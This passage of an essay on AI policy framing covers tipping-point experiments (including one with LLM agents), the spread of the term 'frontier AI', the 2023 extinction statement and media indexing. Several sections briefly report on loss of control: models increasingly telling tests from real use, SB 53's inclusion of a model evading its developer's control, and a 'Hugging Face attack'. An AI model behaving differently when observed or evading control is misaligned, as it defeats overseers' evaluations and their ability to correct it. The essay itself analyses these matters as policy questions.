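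Once all players, or all but one or two, were using the same name, participants planted by the researchers began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and continued until the end. The groups came in pairs, one with a planted minority below 25% and one with a minority of 25% or more. In the five groups with smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five, most ordinary players adopted it, and in groups with minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% did. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

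Ten groups are reasonable evidence that a tipping point exists but weak evidence of exactly where it is. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be a universal value.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) explain the figure by memory. In their model, people say whichever name they have heard most often in their last few conversations. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* reports that the model predicted about 80% of the players' choices when people remembered 12 conversations, which put the threshold at 24.2%. With a memory of 100 conversations, the threshold rose to about 40%. The model is otherwise the same as the one Xie and colleagues used, so the whole gap between 10% and 24% comes from how people weigh what they have heard. If the same is true of policy, a new member of staff should be easier to win over to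 a term than an official who has heard the old one for a decade.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the memory rule shows why a small difference in numbers can matter so much. Suppose each person recalls the last 12 uses they heard and adopts the new term if at least 7 of them were new. Let *c* be the committed share of the population and *p* the share of all uses that are new. The share in the next round is then

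*p′* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × P[Bin(12, *p*) ≥ 7]

The first part is the share of people in the committed minority, who always use the new term. The second is everyone else's share, multiplied by the chance that at least 7 of 12 randomly heard uses are of the new term. At the start only the committed minority use it, so *p* = *c*.

| Round | New term's share of uses, 25% committed | New term's share of uses, 35% committed |
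|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 99.9% |

When 25% of people are committed to the new term, only about 1.4% of the others hear it often enough to switch in the first round, which is too few to keep the process going. When 35% are committed, about 8.5% of the others switch in the first round, making the term common enough that more people switch in the next.

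The tipping point under this rule is about 29%, higher than in the experiment. Most of the difference comes from ties, because someone who has heard six uses of each term keeps the old one. If people with a tie choose at random instead, the threshold falls to about 24.2%, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations. The example also tracks averages in a very large population, whereas in a group of 24, a lucky run of pairings can help a minority. A campaign should not plan around 25%, because the rule for breaking ties can move the threshold by about five percentage points.

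### The repetition with AI agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) describes a similar experiment with AI agents, all copies of the same language model. In each round, two agents picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. They could see their last five rounds but were not told that they belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 still agreed on a letter, and with three of the four models they did so by about the fifteenth round.

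The groups still favored some letters over others. When the choice was between Q and M, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, even though an agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had failed to match twice was more likely to choose M than an agent whose history was the same but with the letters swapped was to choose Q. Small differences like this added up as the agents kept meeting.

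This bias also affected how many committed agents it took to overturn a letter once everyone used it.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

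The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. At the other extreme, the 16 Llama 2 agents were not a minority.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be repeating what they had read about such games in their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models mistook it for a two-player game, and that agents following a memorised script would not have given up an established letter when a minority pushed another. That is a good answer for the tipping results, but it doesn't make the agents a good guide to people, and the original study did not treat them as one. For advocates, the study suggests that some words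 may be much easier to dislodge than others, even when nobody seems to prefer one over another at first.

### How policy debates differ from the game

Players in all these games only want to match and do not care which name wins, but people who work on AI policy usually do. Centola and colleagues' supplement includes a model with such preferences, in which each person multiplies how often they have recently heard a term by how much they gain when it works, and picks the term with the higher score. A term that makes up 60% of recent uses and is worth 1 scores 0.6, so it loses to a term that makes up 40% and is worth 2, which scores 0.8. If everyone values the new term twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10% can win.

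But in that calculation, everyone has the same preference. A safety group gains when people describe AI as a danger to human control, while a chipmaker that wants fewer restrictions may gain when they describe it as a race. Neither will switch just because the other's frame has become common. Failing to match also matters less than in the game, where players lose 10 cents for it. A minister who says "rogue AI" to someone who says "loss of control" will still be understood.

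The threshold also depends on who talks to whom. In the experiments anyone could meet anyone, while in politics a few people talk to a great many others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the decision rules of four language models to simulate 10,000 agents on networks of different shapes. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 16% when committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they had the most connections, and 35% when they had the fewest. This fits Segerie's advice to concentrate on a small number of influential policymakers, but the simulated agents in those positions were committed from the start. A campaign has to persuade the well-connected people first, and they have to keep using its term rather than try it once and return to the old one.

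Group meetings can help a minority even more. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports one simulation in which people talked in groups as well as pairs, and a single committed person overturned the norm in a population of 327. This was an illustrative run under favourable settings, so it shows only that such an outcome can happen.

Opponents can be just as committed. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (2011) cites elections as the obvious example. In the worked example, if 20% of people will never give up the old term, the new one needs about 33% committed to it instead of 29%. If 30% will never give up the old term, there is no tipping point. With 35% committed to the new term, it then ends up with about 42% of all uses, and both terms survive. Opponents can also promote a counter-frame.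 When several committed groups push different terms, the largest group is the one that can win over the majority, according to *Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023). Groups that warn of the same danger under different names may therefore be hindering each other.

Finally, someone in authority can impose a word, as Trump tried to do with "Super Intelligence". An order changes what people under that authority gain by using a term, so a minority doesn't have to spread it first.

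### Which AI labels fit

The model works best for labels that people need to coordinate and have little reason to fight over. "Frontier AI" is a fairly good example. Companies, researchers and regulators all need a name for the most capable AI systems, and most would accept another if everyone else did. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, also fits. Some critics think it is misleading and prefer "confabulation", but they often have to say "hallucination" to be understood. Critics who do so are not a committed minority in the model's sense, so they put little pressure on others to switch.

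"Existential risk" and "AI race" fit the naming game badly, because using them can amount to taking a side. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched understands "existential risk" but may still refuse to use it to describe the problem. "Doomer", a dismissive word for people who expect an AI catastrophe, is even less like a convention. It is useful to its speakers partly because it separates them from the people they are talking about. The naming game can allow for such divisions. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) notes that adding a simple measure of trust can leave a population permanently split between names.

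Among people who study advanced AI, "superintelligence" is a conventional term, but in the dispute over a ban, it matters who gets to define it.

Even when a label becomes standard in this way, people may not adopt the frame behind it. The volunteers who switched to "Mary" had not changed their minds about the face in the picture.

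## How researchers and expert bodies adopt a frame

Unlike players in the naming game, officials have reason to trust some people more than others. A minister who has never trained a language model will often accept a description of the problem from someone who has. Experts can therefore pass on a whole frame along with its label.

### Epistemic communities

Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal International Organization, gave the standard account of how researchers and expert bodies adopt a frame. It describes epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members of such a community share values, beliefs about what causes the problem they address, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

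The values on this list match the moral judgment in Entman's account of a frame, the causal beliefs match the cause, and the policy project matches the remedy. The shared standards of evidence give officials a reason to listen. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that the group's policy goals must follow from its expertise, because experts who seem to have other motives lose their authority.

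In Haas's explanation, officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate, and they often ask for help only after a crisis. Specialists then explain how the problem works and the likely results of each choice, and officials use this to decide what their country should want. Governments had little reason to care about a layer of ozone seven to fifteen miles overhead until scientists explained what threatened it. If some of the specialists take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation can become part of how those institutions routinely work, as in Hajer's second test.

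Cross describes a case in which specialists changed what governments counted as trade. Governments did not at first discuss services as part of trade, but specialists persuaded them to include services in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade. Once governments accepted the idea, the specialists' influence faded.

Some scholars think leaders take technical advice only when it serves aims they already have. Haas answers that leaders facing real uncertainty may not know which policy would serve their aims. But he also reports a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters outside the main political fights.

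Cross summarises earlier research on the conditions under which expert communities are persuasive. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, met some of these conditions in 2023.

| Condition | AI safety researchers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The problem is new or complex, and officials feel a crisis | Met: ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and few officials understood it |
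| Experts can reach the people who decide | Met in Britain, where Yoshua Bengio joined a government taskforce |
| Experts try to influence the terms of the debate before the decision itself | Met: few countries had rules for the most capable models |
| Competing experts are less united | Doubtful: researchers on present harms had a clear position of their own |
| Respected quantitative evidence exists | Mostly unmet: nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened |
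| The proposals fit existing institutions | Met for testing and reporting, unmet for a worldwide halt |

Cross also proposes that a community persuades better when it is united, because officials give more weight to experts who agree. AI safety was less united than it looked. Many of the 17 experts in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. An official who hears from one expert may therefore wrongly assume that the others agree, and could discover the disagreement on asking a second. Haas warns that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question.

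### A paper that defines a term

A frame can enter policy through a definition. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced one example in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The phrase "frontier AI" was already used in 2018, often in Chinese news reports, where it just meant advanced research. The Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective "frontier" in similarly positive terms, as pioneering or innovative.

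In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) gave the phrase "frontier AI" a different meaning. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They added that these capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse, and that models are hard to contain once they spread. Anyone who adopted the full definition also accepted its account of a problem, some of the causes and a reason to regulate.

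But people can borrow a term without its definition. Twenty days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safe development. They defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. The Forum talked about risk, but under its definition a harmless model could count as a frontier model.

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government was letting the industry set the agenda. He was wrong about the term's origin, since the phrase is older and most of the paper's authors worked elsewhere. His complaint about the agenda has more support, because company employees helped write the definition and OpenAI published the paper on its website.

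### Funding and fellowships

Grants and fellowships, like papers, can spread an idea, and they can also produce people who will keep using it for years. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows online forums, and takes a job at an AI company to work on the risks. Others join universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these people form an epistemic community, and that their spread across institutions gives it a lasting voice in the debate. The community sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

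In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow by funding many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund. Much of the community's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) say that predictions of doom shape what that movement funds. They object that this shifts attention from present problems to speculative ones and gives experts too large a role compared with the public.

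Defenders can reply that every research field needs funding. Governments, charities and companies pay for cancer research, climate science and the study of bias in AI, and that doesn't make the results false. Funding explains why many people study a question, but their answers have to be judged on the evidence. The community's work also continued after its best-known donor, the Future Fund, closed when FTX went bankrupt.

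This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss the research because of who paid for it, but a weaker one to worries about how officials count experts. If ten advisers learned the subject in the same fellowship, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately. Funders can also make one risk seem larger than another by paying more people to discuss it. Ahmed and colleagues studied only AI safety, so their account can't show whether its field-building is unusual. A useful comparison would be whether researchers in different fields can publish conclusions their funders dislike and still find work. The disagreements in *Big Picture AI Safety* are modest evidence that people in AI safety can at least dissent.

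A field that trains its own members may also struggle to convince outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building an intellectual world outside universities. One of those strengths is recognition, since officials know what a professorship is but may not know how to judge a popular forum post.

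### Citation and simplification

Citing a term makes it look established, even though the author citing it chooses which definition to pass on. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) takes its definition of "frontier AI", which is based on capability, from the British government. It mentions that other researchers use a definition based on danger and notes briefly that the term has critics. By then the term had passed from researchers to government and back. A reader who finds it in both places may count two independent endorsements when one source copied the other.

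People who work on AI also change frames to suit their listeners. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million Twitter posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. The researchers used software to group words that appeared in similar contexts, such as "singularity" and "wipe out", and used the resulting topics to guide the interviews.

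They found three recurring debates: whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether its development should slow down or speed up. On the moral questions, participants tended to stress either the benefits or the risks. Participants also simplified for other audiences, and one told her family that she sold data. Another said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely", which suggests that stronger language may not win over the profession.

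Anthis and colleagues suggest that simplifying a message can reverse its effect. Investors may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "superintelligence is coming". Their example is Yudkowsky, whom Altman called critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This supports Ngo's worry that alarm can intensify the AI race, although one founder's remark can't show how often that happens.

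Anthis and colleagues make no strong causal claims, and their study is better evidence of the range of frames in use than of why people adopted them. They recruited people who had attended AI events on LinkedIn, most of them managers, data scientists and other practitioners. The interviews and texts were all in English, and one researcher coded the interviews.

### The 2023 extinction statement

Scientists who privately worry about a risk may keep quiet because they expect colleagues to think them foolish. Like any convention, this silence is risky to break alone. A joint statement lets many scientists voice the worry on the same day.

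The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the 22-word sentence on 30 May 2023. In a short preface, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

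The list of names mattered as much as the sentence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Their names, along with those of the heads of the three leading laboratories, made it hard to dismiss the worry as the view of people who did not understand the technology. Less famous researchers could now cite them when raising it.

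The wording made this coalition possible. The sentence includes two of Entman's four parts of a frame, a problem and a judgment about its importance, but no cause or specific remedy. Ten weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed that letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. All of them could sign the later sentence because it didn't commit them to any specific action.

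The timing also helped. Hinton had left Google at the start of May and begun warning about AI in public, and Altman had testified to the Senate about its risks two weeks before the statement appeared. The statement gave journalists and officials a simple way to describe a concern they were already hearing about. The timing also makes its effect hard to separate from that of the other events that spring.

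The statement made it acceptable to discuss extinction seriously, but its signatories went on to support very different policies. It also did not settle the scientific question. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey said there was no evidence of an existential threat. The company signatures also made the statement easier to criticize. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* called for research into harms such as wrongful arrests and discrimination in place of "glorified press releases" about existential risk.

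### Reports commissioned by governments

Officials can use a statement for its famous signatories and a commissioned report for text to cite. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full report, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

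The 2025 report made loss of control look like an ordinary subject for policy by listing it under malfunctions, next to unreliable answers and bias. It defined loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It described broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this, and wide disagreement about how likely it was in the next several years. The 2026 edition again concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but reported progress in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

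An official could now mention loss of control and cite a document that dozens of governments had supported. But the report included only part of the existential-risk frame. It made no policy recommendations, so readers had to look elsewhere for a remedy, and people sometimes used the phrase without the report's careful definition. The Hugging Face attack probably falls outside that definition because people regained control.

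Another weakness of commissioned reports is that governments choose the question and the authors, and can then use whichever findings suit them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and convened a group of experts to propose a policy. The title of their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), made it very likely that readers would use the label "frontier AI". Even so, some people who commented on the draft were confused about the difference between frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence.

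### "Frontier AI" becomes a legal category

By this time several governments had used the label. Britain had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and made the risks of frontier AI the subject of the Bletchley summit. Companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024.

California's vetoed bill also used the word "frontier", but in the name of an office. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill regulated "covered models", and a Frontier Model Division would have helped set the thresholds. The successor bill, SB 53, applied the word to the models, the developers and the law itself. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence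 Act* (2025). The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the first American law on frontier AI safety.

The meaning of "frontier" changed as the term spread. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) includes the Seoul definition but concludes that there is still no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to groups of AI agents and to robots.

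| Date | Who used the term | What made a model "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | It could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | It exceeds the most advanced existing models |
| September 2023 | British taskforce | It could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
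| September 2025 | California's act | Its training used more than 10^26 computing operations |
| November 2026 | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Its capabilities are at the frontier, with no fixed threshold |

Part of the existential-risk frame still appears in California's law, although the definition does not mention danger. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with revenues above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce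 such risks. Both the label and this part of the frame therefore count as built in on the five-grade scale.

The people who wanted strong rules got their description of the problem into law but lost much of what they hoped would follow from it. To answer the bill's opponents, lawmakers dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the incidents that developers must report, so that loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified on that ground.

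Researchers had help from advocacy groups, which sponsored the bill, and from Anthropic, which supported it. Many of the bill's duties built on promises companies had already made. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into obligations the state can enforce. The label was useful partly because companies had already organised their own safety work around it.

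The term "frontier AI" has not been adopted everywhere. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the European Union built its AI Act around "general-purpose AI". Some people in the field choose terms deliberately. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compares six terms and recommends "frontier AI" for discussions of the most advanced models at a given time.

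### Should anyone say "frontier AI"?

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on people to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* sets out the objection that the term moves attention from harm AI already does to hypothetical disasters. A system that wrongly denies someone a job may be far less advanced than frontier models. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor. It connects the frontier with land grabs and gold rushes, and warns that talk of open territory has long been used to justify exploitation.

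Supporters of the term reply that a rule needs a defined class of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a government can oversee frontier systems without hiring many more people because few companies build them. It also argues that society is likely to be least prepared for what the newest systems can do. A law that treated every use of AI the same would burden thousands of small firms and might still miss the dangers that only the largest models create.

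This reply is a better defense of the category than of the word "frontier". SB 1047 defined a similar class and called its members "covered models", a term that doesn't evoke a gold rush. If "frontier" were removed from California's act, the same companies would have the same duties. The argument that the act draws attention away from present harms is harder to answer, because any law has to leave something out. Whether it does so depends on whether legislators treat the act as one law among several or as their whole answer to AI.

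## How journalists adopt a frame

Most people learn about AI and the laws governing it from the news, not from expert reports or the laws themselves. Reporters may have a few hours to decide what an event means. When rushed, they rely on other people's accounts, so the frame they adopt depends heavily on whom they call.

### Officials set the range of debate

American reporters get most of their daily news from government officials. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett compared three explanations for this. Media owners may prefer a narrow debate because it is safer for business. Officials and reporters may need each other, since officials want coverage and reporters have space to fill. Or reporters may believe that elected officials have the best claim to speak for the public.

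Bennett proposed a rule of thumb, called indexing, that fits all three. Journalists match the range of views in their coverage to the range of views among officials who can affect the outcome. People outside government get a respectful hearing mainly when they say what some powerful official is already saying. The range of views in coverage therefore narrows when officials agree, even if most of the public disagrees with them.

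Bennett tested this on the Reagan administration's campaign to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted for about three years. In spring 1986 the White House accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, the opposition collapsed, and the House voted for military aid. Public opinion stayed fairly steady, and an average of almost 60% were opposed in Harris polls. A newspaper that followed the public, or its own liberal editorial page, should have kept up its criticism.

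Bennett gathered 2,148 New York Times news articles and opinion pieces on Nicaragua from January 1983 to October 1986. Two coders used the newspaper's index to record who had voiced an opinion on US policy toward Nicaragua and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and 139 from other Americans. When opposition from Congress fell from 19% to 5% of all opinions in the paper, opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although several regular columnists still attacked the policy. Over 17 periods, the two kinds of opposition tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on the measure.

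Bennett's evidence comes from one newspaper's coverage of one issue. Bennett also measured opposition in Congress by how much of it the Times reported, so some of the correlation could come from editors gaining or losing interest in the whole subject.

Reporters covering AI rely on companies much as reporters covering foreign affairs rely on officials. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 155 used a source from a company, 35 used one from government or politics, and eight used an activist. If reporters index AI stories, meaning that they match the range of views they report to the range of debate among powerful people, they probably follow disagreements among executives as well as politicians. In that case, the signatures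 of three AI laboratory heads on the 2023 extinction statement would have mattered to newsrooms as much as to officials.

Bennett allowed for exceptions. Outsiders get into the news through protests and lawbreaking, but usually in an unflattering light, so coverage of a group that blocks a laboratory's gates may focus on the blockade rather than the group's demands. When officials are in disarray, reporters have less to follow and other voices get through. Reporters can also look abroad. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of a crisis over Libya, found that journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources for views that contradicted the dominant American position. When officials in Washington agree on AI, reporters can call a British minister or a Canadian scientist.

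### The cascade from government to public

Indexing explains how wide a debate becomes but is less useful for explaining which frame wins once it has widened. Entman addressed this with his cascading activation model. He developed it in *Cascading Activation* (2003), an article on the contest over the White House's frame after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a book, *Projections of Power* (2003). In this model, a frame starts with the administration and passes to other Washington elites, such as members of Congress, former officials and lobbyists, then to news organisations and finally to the public. The administration can also speak to journalists directly.

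Frames can also travel back up, from the public to officials. News reports may show angry voters, which may worry members of Congress, who may then press the White House. But it takes more effort to move a frame up than down.

People at each level choose what to pass on, so journalists may not repeat every side when elites disagree. *Some dared call it torture* (2011) found that during the scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Democrats consistently challenged the White House's frames, but the press challenged some and repeated others uncritically. The study draws on social identity theory, which holds that people protect the image of groups they belong to, including their nation. If the same is true of AI coverage, framing AI as a race between countries should have an advantage in American newsrooms, because it puts reporters and their readers on the same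 side.

According to Rowling, Sheets and Jones (2013), open disagreement also affects the public, because people who encounter a counter-frame become less certain and more inclined to question how each side has presented the issue.

### News values and bursts of coverage

Editors also choose stories for their news values, qualities such as conflict, novelty, famous names and a clear winner that make an event seem worth reporting. The race frame offers all of these. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* (2024) compares stories about the AI race to "horse race" election coverage, which dwells on who is ahead and neglects what the candidates would do. It cites research showing that such coverage exaggerates the strengths of leaders and the weaknesses of those behind them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor adds that progress in AI, unlike a horse race, does not follow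 a straight line.

The existential-risk frame concerns very high stakes, but on most days there is no new event to report. A reporter who covered the argument last month needs a reason to write about it again, such as a resignation, a famous convert or an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

Such events can set off a burst of coverage in which outlets cover a subject because others are covering it. Vicsek and colleagues cite research on these "media storms", which suggests that the volume of coverage can itself influence public debate. The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 caused one. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before the launch to 842 in the six months after. They also discarded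 4,827 of the 15,539 articles they first retrieved as complete or near-complete duplicates. Some were copies of other outlets' stories, but others appeared more than once only because the researchers had searched each site three times.

Outlets can also become more alike without copying each other. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer) found that local American newspapers moved to the right where more people watched Fox News. The change took several years, and a main reason seems to have been that local readers' politics had changed.

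These mechanisms make different predictions about a frame that few powerful people support.

| Mechanism | A frame with few elite backers | The same frame after elites split |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on sources | Appears now and then as a critic's opinion | Each camp supplies quotations, so both frames appear as attributed views |
| Indexing | Stays out, or appears in reports of protests | Gets space according to the power of its backers |
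| Cascade | Rarely gets past specialists | Spreads if it also fits what journalists and their audience already believe |
| News values | Gets in when an event or a celebrity provides a story | Gains, because the quarrel is news in itself |
| Bursts | Depends on an event that somebody else caused | Spreads quickly, then fades when attention moves on |

All five explanations predict more coverage after elites split, so an increase in talk of extinction after 2023 cannot show which is right. Renewed agreement among elites would be a better test. Indexing predicts that the losing frame would then disappear from the news, just as opposition to contra aid did in 1986. The news values explanation predicts that it would return with every new incident.

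### Four frames from 2012 to 2020

The largest early count of AI frames comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis news database. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used word lists to search these for four frames.

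For the Competition frame, a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI. For the other frames, most terms could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI.

| Frame | Examples of search terms | Articles | Share of AI articles | Share of the frame's articles that were press releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" | 1,702 | 1.4% | 30% |
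| World Without Work | "mass joblessness", "jobs eliminated" | 688 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Economic Gold Rush | "AI revolution", "golden opportunity" | 670 | 0.5% | 45% |
| Killer Robots | "killer robots", "laws of war", "existential risk" | 480 | 0.4% | 8% |

By 2020 the Competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. It was broader than the race frame because it included rivalry between companies. Killer Robots, which warned of weapons that choose their own targets, had been almost as common in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was working hard to get media coverage. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four. The timing suggests that a campaign can get a frame into the news, but that the frame may not stay there.

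The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts by outlet, covers three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire), which together supplied about 43% of all the AI articles. Almost half of the apparent enthusiasm for an economic gold rush therefore came from organisations paying to announce their own news. Over nine years, The New York Times used the Gold Rush frame seven times and the Killer Robots frame 121 times, while PR Newswire used the Gold Rush frame 208 times and the Killer Robots frame 27 times.

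More than 95% of the AI articles contained none of the four frames, which Imbrie and colleagues took as a sign that policymakers still had room to shape the debate. Many of these articles were financial reports, product announcements or passing mentions. But when the researchers read 250 articles to check the word lists, they found six the lists had missed that arguably should have counted. At that rate, the lists would have missed around 3,000 articles across the whole collection, about as many as the search found. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the shares in the table are probably too low.

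The lists also make the study a poor guide to the existential-risk frame, because the term "existential risk" counted towards the Killer Robots category. An article about a superintelligent system and one about an armed drone could be counted in the same category.

Imbrie and colleagues suggested that talk of competition might have become established among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 and then spread to general readers, which would be a cascade of the kind Entman described. Their evidence was that the frame had declined in specialist outlets in an earlier, smaller study but held steady in their larger one. They did not trace the frame from one group to the other.

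### Danger in the news after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues used software to sort 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation their words describe. The verb "warn", for example, signals a warning, with a speaker and a topic. Linguists call these patterns "semantic frames", but they are much smaller than frames in Entman's sense, because a warning need not name a cause or a remedy.

After ChatGPT's launch, the share of articles containing language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other patterns. Two people read 400 sentences containing such language, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the shares at 31% and 67.5%.

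Much of this increase came from mentions of fraud, abuse and other specific misuses, which belong to the present-harms frame. But the share of these sentences that mentioned a threat from AI without explaining what might go wrong also roughly doubled. Those sentences could support almost any frame, including the existential-risk frame.

The collection ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain the increase. Words for leaders and for people making statements also became more common, as you would expect if journalists relied on elite sources. The researchers did not claim that ChatGPT caused any of these changes.

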